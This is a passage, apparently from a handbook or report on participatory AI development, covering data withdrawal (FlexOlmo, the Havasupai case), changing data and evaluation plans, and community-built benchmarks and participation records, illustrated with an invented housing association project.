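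*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to guarantee that withdrawn data no longer influences a model, but it works only for whole datasets. The developers start with a model trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, trains an additional module on its own data without changing the public part, and hands over only the module. The developers combine the modules into one model, where a component called a router decides which modules handle each piece of text. No module trains on another owner's data, so taking one out removes everything the model learned from that owner.

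The FlexOlmo paper tested this with seven collections standing in for private data, including news, code and Reddit posts. The public model averaged 42.4 across the tests, and the combined model 52.4. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks. In a smaller version with three such collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, moderately below the 51.5 of a model trained on the same data without restrictions and with twice the computing. With equal computing, the unrestricted model was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3.

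Even when contributors keep their data on their own computers, a model trained on that data can reveal some of it. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether they could complete them almost word for word. FlexOlmo did so for 0.7% of the documents, and a model that had not been trained on them did so for 0.1%. Shi and colleagues recommend additional privacy methods for sensitive data.

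FlexOlmo trains a separate module on each owner's data. This suits a group of hospitals or housing associations, because any of them could leave and withdraw its module. An individual tenant would gain much less, because her housing association would have to retrain its whole module to remove her data. Anyone who had already downloaded a module could keep using it even after its owner withdrew it.

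### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

The Havasupai live in and around the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, members of the tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers who hoped to find a genetic cause. The consent form gave a broader purpose, studying "behavioral/medical disorders", but many who signed it understood that the research was about diabetes.

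Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's own account that they come from the canyon. Members of the tribe learned of these studies in 2003, after Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman, attended a student's presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The tribe banned the university's employees from its reservation, and lawsuits followed.

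In 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, provide other assistance and return the remaining blood samples. A delegation went to the university to collect them. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent had covered the later studies. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, maintained that it had.

For more than ten years, the people who gave blood could in theory have withdrawn, but they had no reason to because they did not know about the other studies. People can use a right to withdraw only if they know what the team is doing. The EDPB's draft guidelines describe two kinds of consent. Under broad consent, people agree to an area of research before anyone knows its exact purposes, and the researchers add safeguards to compensate. Under dynamic consent, researchers ask again about each new project. With dynamic consent, the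 tribe would have learned about the migration study, but asking every time is slow and some people will stop replying.

As in the San genome study, the harm also reached people who had never given a sample. Only the tribe as a whole could have prevented it, by withdrawing the entire collection, since an individual could take back only their own blood. The project team and the group should therefore agree at the start who may withdraw the group's data as a whole and by what vote.

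The university could return the blood because it was a physical object. It couldn't recall the published findings, and if the collection had consisted of files, the tribe could never have been sure of getting every copy back.

A workshop's conclusions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a tenant votes for a definition of "urgent" and then leaves the panel. If leaving cancelled the vote, any member could undo a decision by resigning. It is fairer to let the decision stand, take her name off it and publish a statement from her if she wants one. The remaining members can reopen the question if her vote was decisive.

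### The promises on Millbrook

In January, the association asked itself what it could still return or delete if a tenant left in April, July or December. In April, it has only notes and recordings from the meetings. By July, the supplier has her repair records but has not trained the model. By December, the pilot is under way and the model has learned from them. The association could promise the following in its consent form:

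| What a tenant may want back | What the association promises | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Future attendance | She can stop without giving a reason | Always |
| Recordings and transcripts | She can strike out her own words, and the association then deletes the recording | 14 days after each meeting |
| Raw data | The association and the supplier delete her records from the training data within two weeks | Always, but by 31 August to stay out of the first model |
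| Released data | The association publishes only totals for each block, and leaves her home out if she asks | One week before publication |
| Trained model | The supplier retrains the model without her records and deletes the old version | At the end of January and the end of April, then every six months |
| Group conclusions | Her name comes off, and she can add a statement | Name: until publication. Statement: always |

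The association should explain that only the training copies will be deleted, because it still needs its own repair records, for instance to prove that it fixed her boiler. A call handler can assess her requests until the next retraining. The board is also due to compare the pilot with the previous year in January, so the analyst should measure the old model's results before the supplier replaces it.

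### What leaving costs, and how to learn why people left

A participant with the legal right to leave may still feel unable to, for example because she would lose money. If the association paid the panel's £1,200 only at the end, a tenant who had worked 25 of the 60 hours would lose £500 by leaving. The FDA advises that payment in clinical trials should build up as the study proceeds and not depend on finishing it, although a small completion bonus is acceptable. On Millbrook, the association should pay after each meeting, and pay for the whole meeting even if someone leaves halfway through. It should probably not offer a completion bonus, because even £100 could keep a tenant with rent arrears in a process she wants to leave.

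On a panel with three tenants, everyone will also notice when one leaves, and the head of repairs may guess why. The law centre can accept resignations on tenants' behalf and tell the association only that a seat is free. It should keep reviewing any action against a participant's tenancy for the full two years after they leave, or the tenants with the most to fear will lose their protection by resigning.

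Loyalty to the other tenants may be the strongest pressure to stay. If one of them leaves, the other two face three members of staff and can no longer force a tie. At the start, the tenants should therefore choose a paid substitute who receives the same papers and can step in at the next meeting. Fixed terms also help, because if every member's term ends after four months unless they renew it, someone can leave without announcing a resignation.

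The team still needs to know why people leave, because their reasons may also apply to those who stayed. HHS suggests recording the reasons for a withdrawal "if known", and notes that recording each departure may not be useful in long surveys of many people. On Millbrook, the law centre could send the tenant one optional question and not follow up if there is no reply. A phone call from the engagement officer would feel like an attempt to change the tenant's mind.

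It is easier to ask everybody, and an anonymous card after each meeting could include the question, "Have you thought about leaving, and why?" People who are still attending can then warn the team while it has time to respond, and nobody has to explain a departure in person. Some groups give their reasons without being asked, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did in its written advice.

The pattern of departures can be informative even if nobody explains why they left. Suppose four of the 24 tenants who ranked the criteria stop coming, and all four are among the eight from the most dilapidated blocks. If people left at random, the chance of this would be 70 in 10,626, or less than 1%. Without questioning any of the four, the engagement officer can start with the minutes of the last meeting they attended and check whether anyone answered what they said there.

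## Changing data and evaluation plans already made

Suppose the minutes show that in July all four tenants asked the association to inspect flats that rarely report repairs and add the results to the model's data. The analyst replied that it was a good idea, but that he had already sent the data to the supplier in June.

In questions 15 to 17, Birhane and colleagues ask whether a team can still change an earlier decision, the data or the evaluation when somebody requests it. The answer depends largely on what the change would cost at that point and who would pay.

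### Why early choices harden

Changing a data or evaluation plan costs money once the plan is written into a contract. If the supplier has quoted for five years of logs in a fixed format, adding a column of inspection results requires a new quote. The contract may also tie the final payment to a single score, which gives the supplier a financial reason to resist using any other score.

Ethics approval mainly delays changes. Under the US Common Rule, researchers may not change an approved study until the ethics board agrees, unless the change is needed to protect participants from an immediate hazard. Boards can review minor changes through a faster procedure, but a researcher who expects to wait six weeks may decide that a participant's suggestion isn't worth the paperwork.

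Labelled data is hard to change because someone has already paid for it. Meedan's *Can machine learning help stop gender-based violence online?* points out that a team that labels its full dataset before training has few chances to refine the labels. By the time anyone notices a category is wrong, the team has spent its labelling budget.

A team publishes its evaluation protocol to commit itself publicly to a measure, so that it can't pick a flattering one afterwards. Unfortunately, this also gives the team a respectable reason to refuse to change the measure when tenants point out that it ignores something important.

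### Keeping them changeable

Changing the data costs least before anyone collects them. But people often can't tell what is wrong with a category until they try to use it, so early meetings aren't enough, and it helps to start with a small batch. If tenants and plumbers re-code 100 of the 1,000 old repair requests, at £9 each, and find that the categories don't work, the association has wasted £900 and a few days. If they find out only at the end, the association has wasted ten times as much and will probably keep the bad categories.

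A random batch of 100 may contain only a few dangerous faults, so the analyst should add some difficult cases. Meedan does this with active learning. Its team trains a first model, picks out the examples that are difficult for the model, and sends those to people for labelling before the next round. A batch of difficult cases can't show how often the model is wrong in general, so the analyst also needs a separate random sample.

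Changes need their own budget line, as inspections have with their £12,000, or the money will be spent on other parts of the project. The schedule also needs time set aside for changes. If the last workshop is on Thursday and the data is exported on Friday, there is no time to act on anything raised in the workshop.

Before it orders the software, the association could ask the supplier for these contract terms:

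- The supplier accepts extra columns and corrected labels until a stated date, at a stated price.
- Retraining has a fixed fee.
- The association receives the model's score for every test request, as well as the overall result.
- No payment depends on one measure alone.

The third term is easy to overlook. An analyst who has the individual scores can calculate a new measure in an afternoon. If the supplier provides only a summary, answering each new question from a tenant requires another test run, which the supplier may charge for.

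A research team can ask its ethics board to approve a range of changes in advance, so that only changes outside that range need an amendment. For example, the team might ask to let participants reword the categories, add sources of the kinds listed in the application and choose up to three more measures. The board may reject a range that is too vague, and data from new people will normally need its own consent form. Most landlords have no ethics board, but those in Europe may have had to write a data protection impact assessment, which they should review when a change in the data alters the risks.

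### What participants may change in the data

"Data" covers several decisions, and participants can change some of them much more cheaply than others. Categories are the answers that people can choose from when they label a record, and a feature is a piece of information the model uses to make its prediction. For the invented project, the possibilities might look like this:

| Decision | A change tenants might ask for | Cost, and last date for the first model |
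|---|---|---|
| Source | Add inspections of flats with few reported repairs | £12,000 and six weeks; end of June |
| Inclusion rules | Keep requests that tenants cancelled | Half a day; September |
| Categories | Replace the call handlers' codes with "likely to cause harm within a week" | A few hours of discussion, then new labels; end of June |
| Labels | Have tenants and plumbers re-code old requests | £9 a request; September |
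| Features | Count waiting time from the first report of a fault, even if the association closed the request in between | Two days for the analyst; end of June |
| Re-collection | Record calls again for two months, with a better question about danger | Two months and some training; start by the end of June |

Agreeing on a new category is easy, but the association then has to pay for new labels to match. Removing a feature may not remove the information it carried. Amsterdam's team dropped age from Smart Check on its advisory council's advice, but a model may still infer roughly how old someone is from other information, such as an address in sheltered housing.

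A request that arrives too late for the first model may still be met in a later one. The association has already promised to retrain at the end of January and the end of April so that people can withdraw their records. Corrected labels or new inspections can go into the same retraining, and the four tenants could have been told this in July.

### The feminicide data project

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women. Official records are often poor, so activists across the Americas compile their own from news reports, which is slow and distressing work. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes designing datasets and models with these activists to help them find relevant articles.

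*Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that the team involved activists before it built anything. The researchers interviewed ten groups, for 77 to 115 minutes each, and designed the tools with two of them. One partner helped choose the relevant and irrelevant articles used to train the model. On a test of 74 articles, the model was 81% accurate and found 93% of the relevant ones.

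Seven groups then used its email alerts for eight weeks in spring 2021. Every week they rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing:

| What the group tracked | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
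| All feminicides in a region (four groups) | 3.86 |

The first three groups sometimes received no relevant articles, and at other times so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time. The test of 74 articles had not revealed this because it measured how well the model recognised feminicide in general, while these groups needed it to recognise particular kinds.

Dogan suggests several possible causes. The training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, the search query may have missed such articles, and journalists may write about these victims differently or not at all. A team can fix its sample and its query, but neither fix will supply articles about victims whom journalists didn't cover.

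The team revisited its data and model design. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes new datasets for these groups and a new design that combines two models. For police killings, one model is trained on all the articles to recognise police violence, and the other is trained only on articles about police violence to separate feminicides from other cases. In initial evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher fraction of relevant articles than the general model.

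Some of the problem remained. Bhargava and colleagues found that many Black and Indigenous news sources publish on Facebook, in PDF files or only offline, where the system can't collect their stories. News reports also often leave out a victim's race or misgender trans victims. The project also depended on outside services, and one was down so much in late 2021 and early 2022 that the system delivered nothing for more than three months.

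This case is good evidence for question 16 because the first model failed three of the seven groups even though participation had started early. Early involvement reduced the number of mistakes, but the groups got a better model because the team was able and willing to collect data again.

### A newer case, with prices

Some of the same researchers went on to study how the news covers these killings. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) worked with 79 people from 35 countries, including activists and journalists, between December 2024 and October 2025. They aimed to build a dataset of harmful and constructive reporting practices that might later support a tool for journalists.

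The researchers drafted a list of categories from existing reporting guidelines and presented it as a starting point. At the first workshop, 50 participants tried it on real articles, and their comments changed several parts of the plan:

- **Task:** participants also labelled the photographs, because images can blame or sensationalise as much as the text does.
- **Categories:** the team added the use of the passive to excuse a perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language coverage.
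- **Sources:** participants contributed recent articles from their own regions, and later searched for examples of good reporting when they noticed how few the dataset had.
- **Structure:** the team held separate workshops in Spanish and English.

That last change came from a translation problem. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish, participants read it as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. People also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. Separate lists suit each language better but make the data harder to combine.

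Participants in the two later workshops received $60 each, or $100 if they led a discussion group. Afterwards, 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each. They received a base payment of $40, plus $50 to $150 if they did more. Payments for these workshops and the labelling must have totalled about $3,800 to $9,800. That excludes the researchers' time over ten months, which was surely the larger cost. An ethics board had exempted the project from full review, which probably made it easier to change the plan so often.

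According to the people who know the subject, the result is a better description of harmful reporting. It is too early to say whether a tool built on it would improve any newspaper. The researchers deliberately left open whether AI should have a role at all.

### When nobody in the project can change the training data

If the association's online form used a large language model to summarise tenants' messages, neither the association nor its software supplier could change the text the model was trained on, so the answer to Question 16 would be no for that part of the system.

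In their 2024 paper on foundation models, Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. The companies that control the models have little incentive to share decisions, and a model intended for every setting can't reflect the local knowledge that participation is supposed to bring in. Efforts to involve the public directly have stayed within this limit. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for a language model. The developers kept the principles that had wide agreement and left out the more controversial ones. Participants had no say over the training data or where people would use the model.

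Suresh and colleagues therefore propose moving most of the participation to two layers above the base model:

1. The **foundation** is the general model, which its developer maintains.
2. The **subfloor** is shared equipment and rules for one field, such as healthcare. It can include datasets, adapted models, audits and procedures for complaints, and should belong to bodies such as nonprofits, local governments or unions.
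3. The **surface** is a particular tool in a particular place, where the people it affects help decide what it does and whether to have it.

One of their hypothetical examples is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient organisations could pool recordings of different dialects and accents, adapt a speech model to them, and agree on which errors to look for. A single hospital could then test the tool for its own patients, or refuse it, without collecting all those recordings itself. Together, the organisations would also have more bargaining power with the developer than one hospital has.

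The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. It becomes unclear who is responsible when three layers contribute to one harmful answer. A subfloor built to represent too many people could repeat the problem it was meant to solve, and somebody has to run it. All three case studies are hypothetical, so they can't show whether organisations would keep paying for a subfloor after the first grant.

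Later projects have tested parts of the idea. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montréal on images of public spaces. The organisations produced 634 concepts, which the project reduced to six criteria, and 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Mushkani used these to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. Residents then compared the adjusted and original models 2,100 times. They preferred the adjusted one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times.

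When people had a preference, they chose the adjusted model by a wide margin, so communities can change how a foundation model behaves without changing its original data. But more than half of the judgments favoured neither model. Mushkani treats this neutrality as a sign of contested values that people should discuss. It may also mean that two years of work often produced no difference that residents cared about. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

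A smaller team can still choose another base model, rewrite the instructions, add its own documents, limit what the tool may be used for, or drop it. It can also decide how to test the tool, which requires no access to the training data. For a housing association, a useful subfloor might be a few hundred test messages that tenants' groups in several cities write and maintain together, with a note on what a good summary of each must include.

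### How a measure picks the winner

In October, the supplier in the invented project offers two versions of its ranking model. The analyst tests both on 1,000 old requests, 50 of which were hazards, meaning faults likely to harm someone within a week. Hazards are a broader category than the emergencies that call handlers try to catch.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards it flags | 20 | 45 |
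| Hazards it misses | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms | 10 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Share of hazards it catches | 40% | 90% |

Accuracy is the share of all requests that a model classifies correctly. Model A is more accurate than model B because it makes 40 errors and B makes 100. But 950 of the 1,000 requests are harmless, so a model that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. When tenants ask the analyst to count missed hazards, B does better because it misses 5 and A misses 30.

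Accuracy counts a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed hazard is *h* times as bad. A's errors then total 30*h* + 10 and B's total 5*h* + 95, so B is better when 25*h* is more than 85, which means *h* is more than 3.4. The choice therefore depends on whether overlooking one dangerous fault is worse than sending a plumber on about three and a half unnecessary visits. Tenants and plumbers have expertise on that question that the analyst lacks.

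B would find more hazards than A even though the association can afford only 100 same-day visits per 1,000 requests and B flags 140. If plumbers visited 100 of those 140 at random, they would find about 32 hazards. With A, they would find 20 hazards by visiting all 30 flagged requests and about two more by using the remaining 70 visits on other requests. Visiting every request B flags would cost about £32,000 a year extra, at the price on the decision list, and the board can decide whether that is worth it.

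The comparison is also somewhat unfair to A, because the number of flags depends on the threshold. A and B could be the same model with different thresholds. The analyst should also check how many hazards appear in each version's top 100, which is close to the measure the association had planned to use.

If the contract had promised payment for 95% accuracy, the association would have had to pay for model A, or even for a model that flags nothing, but not for model B.

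### Who chooses the harms, the measures and the testers

Mushkani notes in *Voices in the Loop* that research on participatory evaluation treats evaluation criteria as a form of governance because they define success. The people who set the criteria decide which harms count, how to measure them, what level of harm is unacceptable, and whose judgement is final. A team can give participants some of these decisions and keep others.

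Communities have already written their own tests for language models. WinoQueer (2023) surveyed LGBTQ+ people to collect harmful stereotypes, then checked whether models assigned higher probability to sentences containing them than to matching sentences about other people. Around the same time, the group Queer in AI held a workshop on bias bounties, which developers pay to outsiders who find bias. Participants questioned who would own and control such a programme, and wanted communities to do so.

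An evaluation scheme can start from a community's values. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who bring together people who were harmed and people who caused harm, as an alternative to punishment. The nine had nearly 100 years of experience between them, and six came to a group session to check the findings and imagine useful tools. The study produced six principles and twelve questions to ask about a model's answer, including whether it avoids words such as "punishment" and whether it encourages practitioners to respect their own limits.

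Under the scheme, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. They also score each answer from 1 to 5 on every value and highlight the words that explain the score. Wang and colleagues plan to recommend the simplest model that is good enough, since these practitioners have little money. They had not tested any models with the scheme when they published it, so nobody knows how often raters would agree. It would also be worth asking the people who sit in the circles, who may want different things from those who lead them.

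Separating what to measure from how to measure it makes it easier to involve people without technical training. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states. Participants described how images should show objects such as a guide cane or a snake boat, and what would make an image wrong. The researchers turned these answers into scoring rubrics and had an AI model apply them. Automated scoring saves labour, but the researchers found several limitations in the AI judge.

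Changing only who judges a model's answers can change the result of an evaluation. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a health benchmark called Samiksha, which drew on interviews with five Indian civil-society organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. Native speakers and two AI judges compared answers from three models. The people rated one model best overall, while the AI judge GPT-4o rated another best. On individual answers, the two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

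Newer AI judges may match human judgments more closely than these did. Human raters can also be wrong. Samiksha's raters had no reference answers and judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a clear, friendly but medically wrong answer about papaya leaves could score well. Community members are the best judges of whether they can understand and use an answer, but a doctor should check whether it is safe. The civil-society organisations received no payment, while the question writers earned ten rupees a question.

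*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) gave participants more power over the choice of harms. More than 100 disabled people took part in five workshops, and disabled contributors could veto any category of harm they didn't recognise as meaningful. The final list has twelve categories, including pity, erasure and advice to hide a disability. The team wrote 175 prompts and collected answers from three models. Of the everyday prompts, which didn't try to provoke the model, 13.9% produced a harmful answer. One model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

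The raters had experience of disability themselves and still disagreed often. Two of them judged each of the 525 answers, and they split on 143. A fifth rater, with expertise in testing AI systems for failures, settled those cases. The overall rate of harm depends heavily on this step:

| Rule for the 143 disputed answers | Harmful answers out of 525 |
|---|---|
| Count none as harmful | 67 (13%) |
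| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 (24%) |
| Count all as harmful | 210 (40%) |

Kim, Tanase and Mallon report the middle figure and a rate of 17.5% among answers on which both raters agreed. None of the rules is obviously wrong. A team might reasonably want to fix any answer that one of two disabled raters finds demeaning, but doing so could make the model too cautious to discuss disability at all. The community could veto the categories, but one person with testing expertise decided more than a quarter of the verdicts. The workshop participants also came through an employee network, so disabled people without jobs probably had less influence.

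Community-sourced tests can expose gaps in standard benchmarks. Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, collected 4,789 stereotypes about 15 Latin American countries from 83 participants. Methods for reducing bias worked less well on this collection than on popular benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have underestimated the problem.

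A team that deploys a tool should also be wary of thumbs-up buttons. *MonitrLLM* (2026) points out that they record whether an answer pleased someone at the time, but not what the person was trying to do or whether the answer was usable. On Millbrook, a tenant may be happy with a polite reply and still have no heating a week later.

### Changing the measure after seeing the results

Accuracy had already favoured model A when the tenants asked for missed hazards to be counted. A statistician would be right to worry about this timing, because with enough measures to choose from, someone can usually find one that supports the answer they want. If an analyst tries 20 unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of favouring a useless model by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

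Freezing the plan would prevent this, but would also keep mistakes that nobody could have noticed earlier. Medical research faces the same problem. The CONSORT guidelines, which set out how to report clinical trials, allow for a change of outcome after a trial has started, but ask researchers to report it and give the reason. For an AI project, the rules could be:

1. **Date the amendment.** Before anyone calculates the new measure, write down what it is, who asked for it, why, and which results they had already seen.
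2. **Report the old and new measures together.** Nobody may delete the original one, however bad it now looks.
3. **Use fresh test data.** Set aside records at the beginning that nobody opens until an amendment needs them.
4. **Never loosen a stop condition this way.** If the pilot has failed the agreed test, only the body that adopted the test may change it, by a public vote.

*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) recommends something close to the second rule as normal practice, whether or not a plan has been amended. It recommends pairing every aggregate metric with at least one evaluation in which affected communities decide what evidence matters and how to interpret it. A team that does this from the start will have less to amend. The team can also keep the new measure and rerun it as a test on later versions, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026)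 proposes.

The tenants' request does well under these rules. Their reason, that a collapsing ceiling is worse than a wasted visit, would be just as good if it had favoured model A. The amendment would state that they had seen the accuracy figures, and the board would see both rankings. The analyst would then test both versions on another 1,000 requests. With only 50 hazards in the first test, B's true catch rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%, and A's from 26% to 55%. These ranges are far apart, so the second test would probably confirm the result, but it would be much less likely to confirm a claim about one block with four hazards.

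However, new records from the same logs have the same gaps. If tenants in the worst flats have stopped reporting damp, neither batch will include their damp, and both models will look better than they are. The inspections that the four tenants asked for in July would make a better test set, even if they arrive too late for training.

People who oppose the tool can cherry-pick too, by proposing one measure after another until the model fails. The association has promised to run up to three extra tests before the pilot and publish the results, good or bad. This limits cherry-picking without giving the head of repairs a veto. With only three tests, tenants will probably use one to check for missed hazards. Before that test starts, they should write down how many misses they would accept.

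## Recording the answers and checking whether they held

If the tenants write down in October how many missed hazards they would accept, somebody has to find that note in January, when the board compares the pilot with the previous year. By then the analyst may have left, and the head of repairs may remember a higher number. The promises that the association made before recruiting anyone can be forgotten or misremembered in the same way, so the name and date attached to each one help only if they are recorded where people can check them.

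### What to write down

Each entry needs four things: what someone said, the decision it bore on, the reply, and the change that followed or the reason for none. Refusals, departures and calls to stop need entries too, although teams rarely think of them as contributions. By December, the record of the invented housing project might include these:

| What came in | Decision it bore on | Reply | Change, or reason for none |
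|---|---|---|---|
| July: four tenants ask for inspections of flats that rarely report repairs | Data source | Analyst, at the meeting: good idea, but the data went to the supplier in June | None in the first model. The head of repairs will decide by 10 December whether to inspect before the January retraining |
| October: tenants ask the analyst to count missed hazards | Metric | Analyst, within a week: yes | The board sees both measures, with a note that the tenants had already seen the accuracy figures |
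| October: a tenant says there should be no ranking at all | Purpose and deployment | Board, in writing, after its next meeting | None. The board voted 6 to 3 to start the pilot and published its reasons |
| 180 of 1,000 tenants refuse the use of their repair records | Training data | Law centre confirms each refusal | Call handlers assess these tenants' requests |
| Four tenants stop attending after July | Not known | None yet | The engagement officer finds that nobody answered their July request in writing |

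The first and last rows show how two seemingly harmless entries can identify people. Anyone at the July meeting can work out which four tenants left. The local law centre should therefore hold the full version, and the association should get a copy without exact dates or small numbers. On a panel with three tenants, "one tenant objected" nearly identifies the person, so the entry should give the objection without saying how many people made it.

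The record should also keep people's own words, if they agree, because "There should be no ranking" and "concerns about the ranking" are likely to get different replies. At 15 minutes each, 60 entries would take the engagement officer 15 hours over the year.

### The Participation Ledger

Rashid Mushkani describes a much more ambitious record, the Participation Ledger, in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*. This database should let a stranger trace a resident's comment to the change it led to, or a change back to the comments behind it.

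Mushkani's Participation Evidence Standard requires every contribution to come with a record of how the team recruited people, whether the contributor was a resident, a facilitator or a researcher, what the person consented to and what the team paid. The record must also state how long the team may keep the material and what it may use it for. A community organisation could, for example, allow a team to use its material to test a model but not to train one. Details about someone's identity are optional and need explicit consent.

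Mushkani explains the rest with a hypothetical consultation in which residents use an image generator to picture a new waterfront:

1. **Contribution.** Participants notice that the images leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the prompt and their reasons.
2. **Change.** The engineers rewrite the shared prompt and add a rule that requires ramps and continuous paths. Their entry has to link to the contribution.
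3. **Test.** The engineers save a fixed set of prompts, with a scoring guide that participants have defined. The current version of the model passes.
4. **Voucher.** A later version fails the same test. A steward, who has authority to act for the community, issues a Capability Voucher that pauses image generation until the engineers fix the problem and the model passes again.
5. **Credit.** The people who contributed the test receive a Participation Credit because it caught the fault. They can stay pseudonymous, and the organisation decides in advance what a credit is worth.

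The third step adds a check to the record. A team can fix a problem after a complaint and accidentally undo the fix a year later, and a test that runs on every new version would catch that.

A voucher works only within what Mushkani calls the adoption boundary, meaning the systems and contracts that the adopting organisation controls. A steward on Millbrook could pause the ranking there but could not make the supplier change the model for its other customers. Even on Millbrook, the voucher would work only if the board had agreed to obey it.

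The links are also weaker evidence than they look, because they record what the engineers say they changed and why. An engineer could link an already planned update to a convenient comment or leave out an awkward comment. Mushkani lists such selective linking as a main risk and suggests that stewards co-sign changes. People may also submit poor tests to earn credits.

To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash (a short code computed from its content) and the hash of the previous entry. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. An organisation that controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so someone outside the organisation needs a copy. A housing association could get much of this protection by emailing its record to the tenants' association every month.

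A permanent log conflicts with the right to withdraw. Mushkani's partial answer is to store the content elsewhere and keep only its hash in the log, so the team can delete a person's words without breaking the chain.

### What four projects had left out

Mushkani compared the standard with the public documents of four urban projects, all of which used participation in planning or public space. A detail counted as "reported" only if someone could have copied it into the ledger:

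| Detail | Reported | Partly | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the team recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Roles, including go-betweens | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Scope of consent and privacy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Terms of payment | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links from contributions to changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

One of the projects gathered 3,350 prompts and more than 42,000 annotations, but a reader of its documents could not trace a particular piece of feedback to a particular change. Mushkani co-wrote papers from at least three of the four projects, so the low marks can't come from a hostile reading. But the marks apply only to what the projects published, and a team may have paid everyone properly without mentioning it.

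The ledger has had very little testing. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the data format, and planned to interview 8 to 15 procurement staff, community stewards and engineers about which parts are practical. The paper reports no organisation using the ledger in a running service. It does propose a good test for any such record, which is whether an independent reviewer can trace a contribution to its result within a fixed time. On Millbrook, tenants could pick three requests and give the outside reader an hour to trace what came of them.

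### The legibility trap

Better record-keeping may not help if agencies record the wrong things. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public agencies record participation in categories they have fixed beforehand, such as attendance and coded feedback. Even when no one acts in bad faith, the records keep input that fits these categories but omit calls not to deploy a system, which would limit the agency most. They call this the legibility trap, after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify what they govern to administer it.

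They used critical discourse analysis, which treats the wording of documents as evidence of who holds power. They studied 22 documents: eight about a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, seven about facial recognition in Detroit and seven about surveillance rules in Oakland. For each document, they asked whether community members were quoted, paraphrased, represented by a number or left out, and where in the document the community appeared. They also asked which words described the community's input, which words justified the decision, and what people had said in other sources that the document omitted. Both researchers coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not measure how often they agreed.

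Allegheny County began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county's FAQ calls community engagement a priority and mentions six project meetings, but doesn't report what anyone said at them. The process evaluation lists the people the county consulted, including caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. None of the eight documents identifies affected families as participants. Other researchers heard affected families object that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger, but none of the eight documents mentions this objection.

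This is good evidence that the county consulted professionals in place of families, but weaker evidence that its paperwork filtered out an objection. The research with families dates from 2019, so it can't show that anyone raised the point at meetings before the launch. Pandey and Saxena also say they included one community-produced document for each case, but their list for Allegheny has none. The county could still have dealt with the objection in its 2024 evaluation, which covered accuracy and racial disparities.

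In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. The council voted to extend it in September 2020, although the organiser Tawana Petty had told members that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while majority-white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate justified voting for the contract by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena point out that his argument turned a charge about racial surveillance into one preference to weigh against another.

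Petty's words did survive, though, in the WDET radio report that Pandey and Saxena analysed. The opposition was on record, and the council overrode it. Amsterdam's advisory council also had its advice against Smart Check on record, and the city carried on. In both cities, the objectors had no power to make the city act on their objections, and a better record would not have given them that power.

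Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, Pandey and Saxena describe a further harm. People who repeatedly testify about what a system does to them, and get no real answer, may lose the sense that there is anyone to address. After years of organising, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". One person's exhaustion can't establish a general harm, but the remedy Pandey and Saxena suggest is sensible and would take few resources. An institution should treat a missing reply as a failure it must correct, even if the system works perfectly.

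### What happened in Oakland

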